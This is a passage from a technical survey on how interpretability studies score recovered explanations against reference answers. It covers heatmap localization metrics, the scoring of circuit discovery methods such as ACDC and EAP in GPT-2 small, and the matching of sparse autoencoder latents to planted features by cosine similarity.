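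The rankings from the two versions had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 on flat synthetic shapes and −0.17 on the CT scans, where 1 means two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. This suggests that results on simple shapes are a poor guide to how stable a score will be on medical images. The rankings appear to be of reference formats, so they do not show that one heatmap method would overtake another.

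Karagoz and colleagues also tried ten binarization thresholds, from the top 1% of the map to all of it. IoU and the binarized energy score were moderately sensitive to the threshold. The pointing game was very stable, as one would expect, because binarizing a heatmap doesn't move its peak.

### Whether the scores predict how much heatmaps help people

One purpose of heatmaps is to help people judge a classifier's answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 320 members of the public and 11 experts. Participants saw a photograph, the classifier's label and its confidence, then decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw three similar photographs from the training data.

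The researchers compared the scores of heatmaps with the accuracy of the people who saw them, using 150 correctly labeled photographs from each of two datasets. The pointing game allowed a tolerance of 15 pixels, and the box test required an IoU above 0.5. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for the box test. In the other cases, which covered photographs of dog breeds and a second heatmap method, the correlation ranged from −0.12 to 0.07.

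These correlations are weak, but they support only limited conclusions. The study guaranteed only two viewers for each combination of photograph and explanation, so the accuracy figures for single photographs may be noisy, which would push the correlations toward zero. The classifier was right about every photograph in this comparison, so the results cannot show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch mistakes. The correlations are also between photographs within one method, so they cannot show whether a method with higher scores helps people more.

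The study also tested heatmaps from a program that finds the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. On ImageNet, people who saw these heatmaps were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for Grad-CAM and 72.4% for no heatmap. People who saw the similar photographs did better, at 76.1%. A heatmap that covers the object may only show people what they can already see.

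### When the evidence lies outside the object

All four criteria penalize a heatmap for highlighting the background, even when the classifier uses it, as when it recognizes boats partly by the water around them. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) therefore treats these scores as a proxy, and also measures how the classifier's output changes as highlighted pixels are removed or added back.

Choe and colleagues illustrate the problem with ducks. Photographs of ducks contain a lot of water and not much of the ducks' feet, so a patch of water can be better evidence for "duck" than a patch showing feet:

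p(duck | water) > p(duck | feet).

Suppose a heatmap gives each patch exactly the right probability. Any threshold low enough to include the feet will also include the water, so no threshold can recover the duck's outline. They proved that a perfect outline is possible only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

Similar cases occur in ordinary tests. Zhang and colleagues list as failures a heatmap for "sink" that peaked on the faucet and one for "skis" that peaked on the poles. Sinks usually have faucets, so the classifier may well have relied on the faucet, in which case the heatmap was right. Rao and colleagues show a classifier that treats a person as evidence for a bicycle. In medicine, *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) discusses a set of brain scans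 in which earlier researchers could predict the tumor type from parts of the image outside the tumor.

That paper's title refers to training a model so that its heatmaps fall inside the marked regions. Rao and colleagues did this by using the energy score as a training target, and found that it can help a model handle unfamiliar backgrounds. But once a model has been trained to produce a high energy score, the score is weak evidence about what the model relies on.

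The usual approach is to build a dataset in which the experimenter chooses where the evidence is. *xaitimesynth* (2026), for instance, describes software that generates artificial time series and records which time steps carry the signal. If nothing else in the data predicts the label, an accurate classifier must use those steps, and a heatmap that highlights others instead is wrong.

This answers much of the objection, provided the experimenter really controls the evidence. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested heatmaps for a detector of AI-generated photographs, using 368 images in which an AI tool had edited a chosen area. With one of the three tools, a median of 34.5% of the changed pixels lay outside that area, compared with 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two. A detector could therefore respond to a real trace of the first tool's editing in a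 place that the reference marks as background.

Even a perfectly controlled dataset shows only where the useful information is, not how much of it the classifier needs. A network could tell triangles from squares by a single corner. A heatmap that highlights 45 pixels of a 100-pixel triangle might therefore be exactly right but still fail an IoU threshold of 0.5.

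## How circuit studies count a recovered component or connection

Circuit researchers usually define a match by choosing a unit, meaning the kind of item on the reference list, rather than by setting a number like the tolerances and IoU cutoffs used for heatmaps. Scoring with a coarse unit misses mistakes that a finer unit would catch, so the choice of unit affects scores much as a matching threshold does.

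### Circuit discovery as edge classification

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC as an edge classifier, counting the edges of the published circuit as positives. ACDC works backward from the output and deletes each edge if replacing its value changes the model's output probabilities by less than a tolerance τ. It does not rank the edges, so each point on the ROC curve requires a separate run with a different τ.

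The researchers adapted two older methods and compared them with ACDC. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns an on-off switch for each component, and a penalty controls how many stay on. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) uses gradients to rank components and keeps the top k.

Some runs of ACDC and SP were worse than others on both rates. The curves omit those runs and connect the remaining points with "pessimistic" steps, which go right before they go up. This amounts to assuming that, between two runs, all the additional false edges are added before any additional correct ones. The area under the curve therefore depends partly on how many values of τ the researchers tried, since widely spaced runs leave large steps.

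### Why a low false-positive rate can hide many false edges

The IOI reference contains 1,041 of the graph's 32,923 edges, or about 3%. A method could return all 1,041 correct edges and another 1,041 that are wrong.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1,041 / 1,041 | 1.00 |
| False-positive rate | 1,041 / 31,882 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 1,041 / 2,082 | 0.50 |

This result is almost in the top left corner of a ROC plot, and any curve through it has an area of at least 0.967, yet half of the proposed circuit is wrong. At a false-positive rate of 10%, which still looks small on a plot, the circuit would include about 3,188 false edges, and its precision could be at most 25%.

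Conmy and colleagues note that most points on their published curves came from runs that kept more than 10% of the edges, although they didn't expect such large circuits to matter much. Against the IOI reference, a circuit that large cannot have a precision above 32%. ACDC's area under the curve of 0.869 on IOI is therefore weak evidence of how well it does at the sizes researchers care about. A plot of precision against recall would be more informative, because neither measure counts the tens of thousands of edges that the method correctly ignored.

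### The same circuit in different units

Circuit papers use at least four units. The table gives the number of candidates in GPT-2 small for each.

| Unit | Candidates | What a match requires |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head | 144 | the right head |
| Head or MLP | 156 | the right component |
| Head at a token position | 2,016 for a 14-token prompt | the right head in the right place |
| Edge | 32,923 | the right sender, receiver and type of input |

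An attention head has separate query, key and value inputs. Queries and keys determine where the head attends, and values determine what it copies. Conmy and colleagues counted edges into each input separately, so an edge into a head's query does not match an edge from the same source into its key. With a single input per head, GPT-2 small would have had only 11,611 edges.

Recall can depend heavily on whether a study counts component types or edges. On the Greater-Than task, one ACDC run found all five types of component in the published circuit, so its recall by component type was 100%. The run returned 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. But the reference circuit for this task has 262 edges, so recall by edge was at most 26%.

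Distinguishing between token positions also makes a test stricter. The original docstring circuit study examined each head separately at each position and found that one head did two different jobs at two positions. Conmy and colleagues left positions out of their graph because, with such long prompts, including them would have made the experiments much slower. ACDC could therefore find that head but could not show that it had two jobs.

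Methods also differ in the unit they work with, so a comparison often requires converting one unit to another. SP and HISP choose components. To score them on edges, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two chosen components, which means that one wrong head can add many false edges. The team also scored all three methods on nodes, which they considered fairer to SP and HISP. These are the areas under the ROC curve for IOI when each method tried to preserve the logit difference:

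| Method | Scored on edges | Scored on nodes |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.589 | 0.777 |
| HISP | 0.836 | 0.728 |
| SP | 0.707 | 0.797 |

HISP is the best of the three methods on edges and the worst on nodes. But when the methods tried to preserve the model's full output probabilities instead, ACDC ranked first, SP second and HISP third on both edges and nodes in all three language-model tasks. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness also changed when they ablated edges instead of whole heads.

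Even when the ranking holds, the scores are not comparable across units. In the runs that preserved output probabilities, ACDC scored 0.880 on IOI nodes and 0.869 on edges, but this does not mean that it is slightly better at finding nodes, because the two tests have different candidates and different proportions of correct answers. For example, the original circuit contains 18% of GPT-2 small's heads, while the edge reference contains 3% of the edges, so random guesses would have much higher precision on heads.

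### Comparing a fixed number of components

Another approach is to give every method the same number of guesses. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) did this for six methods in the IOI test described earlier, in their CircuitKIT paper, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The last two columns of the table below give faithfulness when the signals outside the circuit come from altered prompts (patching) or are set to zero (ablation). EAP is edge attribution patching, and EAP-IG and EAP-GP are variants that average the gradient over several steps.

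| Method | Reference heads found | Recall | Jaccard | Patching | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| EAP-IG | 9 of 15 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 1.000 | 0.698 |
| EAP-GP | 10 of 15 | 0.667 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| IBCircuit | 5 of 15 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.490 | 0.709 |
| ACDC | 2 of 15 | 0.133 | 0.071 | 0.208 | 0.039 |
| CD-T | 0 of 15 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.894 | 1.000 |

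EAP and EAP-IG recover the same number of reference heads, but their ablation scores differ by almost 0.2. EAP-GP recovers the most reference heads and has the second-lowest ablation score. Seth and colleagues conclude that papers should report both overlap and faithfulness, because neither can substitute for the other.

That advice is sound, but the table supports it less strongly than it seems to, because the two kinds of score appear to describe different sets of components. The overlap scores cover the top 15 components. The faithfulness tests used a setting that, in the toolkit's other experiments, kept about 70% of components, which would be about 109 of 156 in GPT-2 small. CD-T's larger circuit may therefore include many reference heads that ranked below its top 15, so its perfect ablation score does not show that GPT-2 small can do the task without those heads.

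CD-T's score of zero also depends on which types of component the reference includes. Twelve of CD-T's 15 components were MLPs, which this reference leaves out. Conmy and colleagues' IOI reference includes the connections between heads and MLPs. The same twelve MLPs would count as hits if CD-T were scored on the nodes of that reference.

ACDC may have scored low because a variable number of edges was converted into a fixed number of components, which is how Seth and colleagues explain the result. Its top 15 included all twelve heads in layer 10. Each method was run only once, so small differences in the table may not be repeatable.

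### Three different results for IBCircuit

IBCircuit found five of the 15 heads in that test, but its results look considerably better in the paper that introduced it. The method adds noise to every head, learns how much can be added to each before the model's output changes, and keeps the heads that received the least.

*IBCircuit* scores its method on attention heads, using ten circuit sizes from 10% to 100% of the nodes. On IOI, its ROC curve was better than those of ACDC, SP and attribution patching, but on Greater-Than it was worse than ACDC's. The researchers suggest that Greater-Than is harder for their method because many answers are correct. The ten sizes also give little detail about small circuits, where it is most needed. Only the 10% circuit, with 14 of GPT-2 small's heads, is smaller than the original 26-head IOI circuit, because the 20% circuit already has 29.

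*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a third test, which ran IBCircuit on GPT-2. The nodes IBCircuit selected did not form a connected path from input to output on either of the paper's tasks, so there was nothing to score.

The choice of unit may explain part of the disagreement. The original paper's candidates were attention heads, CircuitKIT added whole MLPs, and Zheng and colleagues added individual MLP neurons, of which GPT-2 small has 36,864. Each addition gives the method more components it could select instead of a reference head. The three tests also used different software and settings, so their results can't show how much of the difference comes from the unit.

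### Counting wrong edges

Structural Hamming distance (SHD) avoids the problem of true negatives by counting only mistakes. When the direction of every edge is known, as it is in a transformer, SHD is the number of missed edges plus the number of false ones, so a perfect circuit scores 0.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used it to test CircuitLasso, which looks for circuits without intervening on the model. CircuitLasso records activations on many prompts and fits a regression that predicts each later component's activation from those of earlier components. A penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, and the nonzero ones become edges. The researchers averaged activations over tokens, so their circuits don't distinguish between token positions.

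They ran it on InterpBench's 16 main synthetic tasks and its IOI task.

| Method | Mean SHD | Mean time per task |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

Yin and colleagues claim that the linear version is comparable to EAP-IG but faster, not that the two are statistically equivalent. On the 16 synthetic tasks, the two had identical results on 11 and differed by at most one edge on the other five. Missed edges made up 81% of the linear version's errors and 75% of EAP-IG's. The paper reports a "false-positive rate" of 0.44 for the linear version, but this is the average number of false edges per task, not the false-positive rate on a ROC curve.

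An SHD of about three can be a large error for circuits this small. None of the first eight tasks in the per-task results seems to have more than eight true edges, and some have only two or three. On one task with three true edges, EAP, EAP-IG and linear CircuitLasso each had an SHD of 5, while an empty circuit would have scored 3. Papers should therefore report SHD alongside the number of true edges or the empty circuit's score.

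The same applies to large circuits. In the IOI example above, a method that returned all 1,041 correct edges and 1,041 false ones would have an SHD of 1,041, and so would a method that returned no edges. SHD treats a missed edge and a false one as equally bad, which may not suit a researcher who wants a complete list of candidates to check by hand.

Distances are also hard to compare between papers. Geng and colleagues' longer edge list for one InterpBench task had 587 entries. Counted that way, a single wrong component could add dozens of errors, but it could add only one or two under Yin and colleagues' method.

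### Recovery without a penalty for extra components

Zheng and colleagues report only recall. Their method, S³martCirc, learns which heads and neurons a task needs while assigning each one a role. To test it on IOI, they selected 50, 100, 150 or 200 nodes, removed any that were not connected to the input and output, and measured how much of the published circuit remained. S³martCirc recovered more of it than most of the other methods. Only activation patching, which tests each node separately by replacing its activation, did about as well.

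This score does not penalize a method for returning too many nodes. A circuit that kept all 200 nodes connected and contained all 26 reference heads would have a precision of only 13%. On a second task, predicting the last letter of an acronym, S³martCirc found four of the eight heads in a published circuit. Its circuits averaged about 60 nodes, so roughly one node in 15 was one of the published heads.

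Recovered components that are missing from the reference list are not necessarily mistakes. The original IOI study left the MLPs largely unexamined, so we cannot use its list to determine whether a given neuron belongs in the circuit. Recall is a reasonable choice when the reference covers only some of the candidates, provided that every method returns the same number of them. The pruning step can break this condition by leaving different methods with circuits of different sizes.

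Zheng and colleagues also disabled the nodes to test whether they matter. On IOI, disabling S³martCirc's circuit of about 76 nodes reduced GPT-2's accuracy by 96%, and disabling activation patching's circuit of about 39 nodes reduced it by 71%. Disabling random circuits of 77 nodes had no effect. This is good evidence that the selected nodes are important, but a component that GPT-2 needs for all text would pass the same test without being part of an IOI mechanism.

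### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures instead

In 2025, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which mostly avoids reference circuits. One of its two tracks is about finding circuits. For ordinary language models, it measures how faithful a method's circuits are as they grow:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is a measure of task performance such as the logit difference, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. A circuit that performs as well as the full model has an f of 1.

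MIB summarizes f across circuit sizes in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under f, so it is higher for circuits that do the task well, even if they do it better than the full model. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1, so it is lower for circuits that behave more like the full model. For example, leaving out the negative name mover heads in IOI, which make the right answer less likely, can raise the performance ratio but may worsen the distance.

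To compare circuits made of different units, MIB measures their size with a weighted edge count. An edge counts as one, a node counts as all of its outgoing edges, and part of a node counts as the same fraction of those edges. In GPT-2 small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, while a head in the last layer has two. Including half of the neurons in a first-layer head's output therefore adds 204.5 edges to a circuit's count.

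Counting the edges in each circuit puts circuits of heads, edges and neurons on a common scale of size. It does not make their recovery scores comparable, because an edge count does not measure which parts are correct. It also favors methods that choose single edges, since choosing a whole head adds all its outgoing edges to the count, even if the task uses only one.

MIB includes a recovery test, but only for one InterpBench model. It scores recovery by the area under a ROC curve for edges, much as Conmy and colleagues did.

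BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, based its 2025 shared task on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods in the circuit track and improved on the earlier results, partly by combining the scores of several methods. The improved circuits were more faithful for their size, though not necessarily closer to the model's actual mechanism.

### What exact matching misses when heads are redundant

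Exact matching assumes that each job belongs to particular components. If several heads can do the same job, which one a method finds may depend on how it searches.

Suppose heads A and B both copy the right name, and either is enough for a correct answer. Activation patching replaces one head's activation at a time. The other head still copies the name, so neither seems to matter and the method misses both. ACDC tests the heads in order and permanently removes any that make little difference. If it tests A first, it removes A, then keeps B because removing B as well would make the answer wrong. If it tests B first, it keeps A instead.

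Against a reference that lists both heads, patching has a recall of 0 and ACDC a recall of 0.5. If the reference lists only A, the ACDC run that kept B gets one false positive and one miss, even though its circuit works. Conmy and colleagues tested higher-numbered heads first and report that the order affected their results in one case. A head's number within its layer is unrelated to its function.

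The backup name mover heads in IOI closely resemble this example, though real models are less tidy. A method that never disables the ordinary name movers is unlikely to report the backups, even though they are eight of the 26 heads on the list.

A method's recall also depends on the goal it is given, so low recall does not necessarily mean the search was poor. When ACDC's goal was only to keep the logit difference high, it found no negative name mover heads at any threshold, because removing them increases the difference. When the goal was to preserve the full output probabilities, it did find them, but only with a very small threshold τ. One such run kept 443 edges and included several heads that the original study had not listed.

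An unlisted head may also be useful. On the docstring task, ACDC returned one head missing from the original eight-head circuit. The researchers who found that circuit later added the same head because it improved performance.

### What credit by function or layer would concede

A study could accept any head that does the same job as the listed one. Any name mover would then match any other, and the study would report how many of the circuit's jobs the method found. The Greater-Than result of five component types out of five is already a score of this kind.

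Finding one name mover head shows that the method can detect that step, but not that it has found all the heads involved. This matters when removing a behavior from a model, because the missed heads could continue to produce it.

Researchers also have to decide which heads do the same job. Zheng and colleagues use only two roles, which they assign by how much a node changes the pattern of similarities between tokens. "Passthrough" nodes mostly move information, while "functional" nodes transform it. Name movers and negative name movers are both functional, even though they have opposite effects on the answer. Zheng and colleagues do not use these roles to count matches, and the roles would be too broad for that.

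Narrower roles may not be stable. In the acronym circuit, earlier researchers found that two heads could each act as a "bridge" that passes letter information along or as a "letter mover" that promotes the right letter, depending on the intervention. S³martCirc labeled one passthrough and the other functional. Zheng and colleagues explain that their method records each head's dominant role across many examples. Whether a head with two roles matches a reference head will therefore depend on which experiment defines the role.

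Credit by layer is easier to apply but much more lenient. The 26 IOI heads occupy 11 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, so a rule that required only the right layer would accept 132 of its 144 heads. All twelve layer-10 heads that ACDC returned in the CircuitKIT test would count as hits. Layer credit makes more sense for InterpBench's IOI model, whose reference specifies nothing finer than layers.

A stricter form of functional credit would require an experiment. Researchers could disable the listed head and check whether the reported head maintains the behavior, as the backup name movers do. They would have to set a matching threshold for how much of the behavior must survive.

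## How learned features are matched to known ones

A sparse autoencoder almost never learns a planted direction exactly, so a recovery test for features has to define how close is close enough. Most papers measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between a learned direction d and a planted direction f:

cos(d, f) = (d·f) / (‖d‖ ‖f‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite, regardless of their lengths. Two papers that use it can still differ in which directions they compare, whether opposite directions count as a match, how many times one learned direction can be matched, and what threshold they set.

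### Which directions to compare

An autoencoder consists of units called latents. Each latent has an encoder direction, which determines how strongly it responds to an activation, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction when it is active. Most latents are inactive on any given input.

Recovery tests usually compare decoder directions, because the autoencoder rebuilds the activation from them. But a decoder direction doesn't show when the latent fires, so a latent could have exactly the right direction and never fire when the feature is present.

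Cosine similarity also puts some designs at a disadvantage. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies autoencoders whose decoder directions have only a few nonzero entries. If a direction has d nonzero entries out of m, its cosine with a direction spread evenly over all m entries can't exceed √(d/m). With 50 nonzero entries out of 512, the maximum is 0.31. A latent with such a direction would fail a threshold of 0.9 even if it fired exactly when it should. The paper therefore uses cosine only to complement another measure, the overlap between the inputs on which two latents fire.

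Matching criteria also differ in how they treat the sign of the cosine similarity. Signed matching accepts only directions that point the same way, while unsigned matching takes the absolute value, so a cosine of −0.95 counts as 0.95. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses signed cosines, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use unsigned ones. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* that the opposite of a feature often stands for a different or even contradictory concept. That is a good reason to keep the sign, although their own recovery score ignores it.

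### How one learned direction can count twice

The simplest assignment rule is best match. For each planted feature, the researcher finds the most similar latent and checks whether the similarity passes the threshold. One latent can be the best match for several features.

Suppose two planted features lie 40° apart, and the autoencoder has learned a single direction halfway between them. That direction's cosine similarity with each feature is cos 20°, or about 0.94.

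| Assignment rule | Features recovered at 0.90 | Features recovered at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Best match | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| One-to-one | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

At a threshold of 0.90, best-match scoring gives a perfect score to an autoencoder that has merged the two features. One-to-one assignment counts each latent only once, which halves the score. A stricter threshold also fixes the problem here, but it wouldn't if the features were exact opposites and the matching ignored sign, because a latent aligned with one feature would then match both with an absolute cosine of 1.

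For one-to-one assignment, researchers usually use the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest total similarity. This can have an odd side effect when a threshold comes afterward. Place feature A at 0° and feature B at 36° in a plane, with latent P at 20° and latent Q at 62°. The cosines are:

| | Latent P | Latent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Feature B | 0.96 | 0.90 |

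The Hungarian algorithm pairs A with P and B with Q because those pairs have the higher total similarity. At a threshold of 0.95, neither pair passes, even though B and P would pass if paired with each other. To avoid this, one can first discard every pair below the threshold and then find the largest possible set of one-to-one matches.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the Hungarian algorithm without a threshold and report the average cosine of the matched pairs. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the average can be the same whether an autoencoder finds every feature roughly or finds some exactly and misses the rest. They also report a uniqueness score. They find the planted feature nearest to each latent, then divide the number of different features found this way by the number of latents. A low score means that many latents share the same few nearest features. The score would not reveal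 the problem in the 40° example, where a single latent is the best match for two features. Detecting that would require counting how many different latents serve as best matches.

### Where the threshold comes from

A latent can pass a signed cosine threshold τ for two features only if the cosine between those features is at least 2τ² − 1, because the angle between them can be at most twice the angle that τ allows.

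| Threshold τ | Largest angle allowed | Cosine two features need to share a latent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 46° | −0.02 |
| 0.80 | 37° | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 26° | 0.62 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 0.81 |

At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.70, a latent halfway between two unrelated features can match both, while at 0.95 this can happen only if the features point in nearly the same direction.

Chen and colleagues built this idea into their threshold. They proved that a simplified version of their training method recovers every planted feature under certain conditions, and they needed a rule for counting recovered features in their experiments. They take θ, the smallest angle between any two true features, and set

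τ = cos(θ/3).

The threshold defines a cone around each feature, and the cones can't overlap, so a latent inside one is close to that feature and no other. With 256 random features in 48 dimensions, the threshold was 0.946, which means the two closest features were about 57° apart. The researchers then varied how often features occurred together. Recovery fell sharply when some feature appeared in about one in 16 of the inputs containing another feature.

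The formula is well justified, but it guarantees only that a match is unambiguous. If all the features were at right angles to each other, the threshold would fall to 0.87, and a latent 30° away from a feature would count as having found it. If just two of the 256 features had a cosine of 0.9, the threshold for all of them would rise to 0.99. The recovery score ignores signs but the formula does not, so a latent could still match two nearly opposite features. This probably did not affect the experiments, since random directions in 48 dimensions are very unlikely to be that close to opposite.

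Other papers simply choose a threshold. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* counts a feature as recovered if its match scores above 0.8. This is lenient, but the choice hardly matters for one result. When all 3,200 planted features were equally common, a BatchTopK autoencoder, which keeps the strongest responses across a batch of inputs, recovered only three, and a stricter threshold could only have lowered that number. A TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs between 7% and 9%, almost all of them common features.

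### Matches that never fire

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether latents that pass a cosine threshold also behave like the features they match. It used a small model that compresses 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, and the training objective gave some features more weight than others. The model dropped the 10 least important features and kept the other 22.

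Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents on the model's activations and counted a feature as recovered if its best match had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90. The table gives averages over three training runs for TopK autoencoders.

| Latents kept per input | Reconstruction error | Share of the 22 features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.53 |
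| 4 | 0.0106 | 1.00 |

The autoencoder with the best reconstruction had the worst recovery.

For each matched pair, Bal ran two causal tests. In the ablation test, Bal presented the feature on its own, set the matched latent to zero, and compared the drop in the model's output for that feature with the average change across the outputs for all other features. In the steering test, Bal presented inputs without the feature, forced the latent on, and measured how much the feature's output rose.

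In the autoencoder that kept 4 latents, the median ablation effect on the target was 169 times the effect on other features. In the one that kept 13, the median was zero, because in 17 of the 22 pairs the matched latent never fired in 500 presentations of the feature. Those 17 are 77% of all the pairs, and only one of them had passed the 0.90 threshold, so the abstract is misleading when it describes them as up to 77% of the features that passed.

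Bal later retrained both autoencoders with software settings that make the results exactly repeatable. The autoencoder that kept 13 latents now recovered 18 of the 22 features, or 82%, though three of the 18 matched latents never fired. The other recovered all 22, though two of its matched latents never fired. Bal attributes the difference to the new settings producing different weights, and stresses that the overall finding still held. But the jump from 11% to 82% far exceeds the spread between the original runs, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for this kind of autoencoder.

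The retrained autoencoders show why some excellent matches never fire. The small model had stored some features as opposite directions, such as features 1 and 8, which had a cosine of −0.9998. The better autoencoder learned one latent for both, and under best match that latent counted as a match for each. It fired every time feature 1 was present but never for feature 8, because latents in these autoencoders respond only to the positive side of a direction. Forcing the latent to a negative value still raised feature 8's output strongly and specifically, so the direction was useful for steering feature 8 but not for detecting it.

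All five silent matches in the retrained autoencoders came from opposite pairs like this one, and signed matching would have rejected them. Ignoring the sign caused most of the silent matches in this experiment, although cosine similarity is usually criticized for ignoring the encoder. When Bal repeated the run on a different operating system, however, another latent passed the threshold with a cosine of 0.924 but never fired, and its feature was not part of an opposite pair.

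One-to-one assignment would also have prevented the double credit, but Bal deliberately avoided it because a latent that best matches two features reveals something about the autoencoder that an assignment algorithm would hide. That is a good reason to publish the list of best matches, but not to count both features as recovered. A paper can report a one-to-one score and list the shared latents separately. It is also easy to check whether each matched latent fires. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do something similar by treating each latent as a classifier for its nearest feature and reporting precision and recall.

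Double credit also appeared in a real language model, GPT-2 small. Bal wrote prompts for 83 concepts, estimated a direction for each from the difference between prompts with and without the concept, and compared these directions with a published autoencoder for the model. One latent was the best match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Bal lowered the matching threshold to 0.5 because the reference directions were rougher, but only seven of the 83 concepts had a match, and one of the seven matched latents never fired.

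### Almost no matches at 0.95

Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, applied a stricter criterion to a larger problem. The experiment follows a published open problem that specifies the data, the training and the matching rule, so the threshold was set before there were any results. It tests how an autoencoder handles nested features, where one fires only if another does, as "dog" implies "animal". The autoencoder might recover both features or merge them into one direction.

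The data contain 256 random features in 64 dimensions, with up to about eight active at a time. Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders (ten settings with 20 random starts each) using an L1 penalty, which discourages large responses. Full recovery required matching every feature to a different latent, with a signed cosine of at least 0.95 for each pair.

None of the 200 autoencoders recovered all the features, and none merged any pair under the problem's definition. Only 215 of 51,200 possible assignments (0.42%) passed the threshold, although the reconstructions were nearly perfect. Plascencia calls this a diffuse phase because most learned directions lay far from every true feature and the latents fired 10 to 28 times as often as the features.

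The paper also counts the features whose best match reaches 0.90. In the settings below, half the features belonged to nested pairs.

| Latents | L1 penalty | One-to-one at 0.95 | Best match at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0001 | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 6.0% |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 512 | 0.001 | 3.6% | 13.4% |

Across all ten settings, the share rises about eightfold, from 0.42% to about 3.3%. The two counts differ in both threshold and assignment rule, but the threshold almost certainly explains the whole increase. Best match could count a latent twice at 0.90 only if two features had a cosine of at least 0.62, and even the closest pair among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions usually has a cosine of only about 0.5.

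The conclusion that these autoencoders fail to recover the features holds at either threshold, since even the best setting finds only 13% of them at 0.90. Comparisons with other papers are less reliable, because moving the threshold by 0.05 could alone produce an eightfold difference. A threshold of 0.95 is at least reasonable for these data, since Chen and colleagues' formula would give about 0.94 for features like these.

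When Plascencia doubled the training of the best-aligned 256-latent setting, the number of features above 0.90 stayed at about 23. Another 3,300 autoencoders, trained with a more common optimization method across all 165 settings in the problem, also produced no full recoveries. These results cover only one simple autoencoder design and one random set of features, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that designs can differ greatly on the same data.

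### Matching two training runs

Real language models have no planted features to compare with, so researchers often compare two autoencoders with each other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model. Both had about 32,000 latents and saw the same data in the same order, and they differed only in their random starting weights.

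Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They called a latent shared if both runs gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. By this definition, 42% of latents were shared, compared with 30% for a larger autoencoder with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B. Even when they compared nine autoencoders for the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others.

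The data give some support to the threshold of 0.7, though it would be very loose for planted features. The cosines of the matched pairs formed two clusters, one high and one low, so a threshold between them sorts most latents clearly. Requiring the encoder and decoder to agree also makes the test stricter. The assignment rule mattered little in this case, since best match gave almost the same share as the Hungarian algorithm.

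The paper's sample descriptions also seem to support the threshold, but only weakly, because for pairs below 0.7 the researchers deliberately picked cases where one latent had a good description and the other a poor one. In a pair with an alignment of 0.75, both latents respond to percent signs, while in a pair at 0.44, one responds to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation.

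In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) used the same definition to study how much training data an autoencoder needs. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with one trained on 500 million. The results below are for the language model Gemma-2-2B. The ReLU autoencoder is the older design with an L1 penalty.

| Autoencoder | Tokens | Encoder and decoder give the same partner | Shared at 0.7 |
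|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

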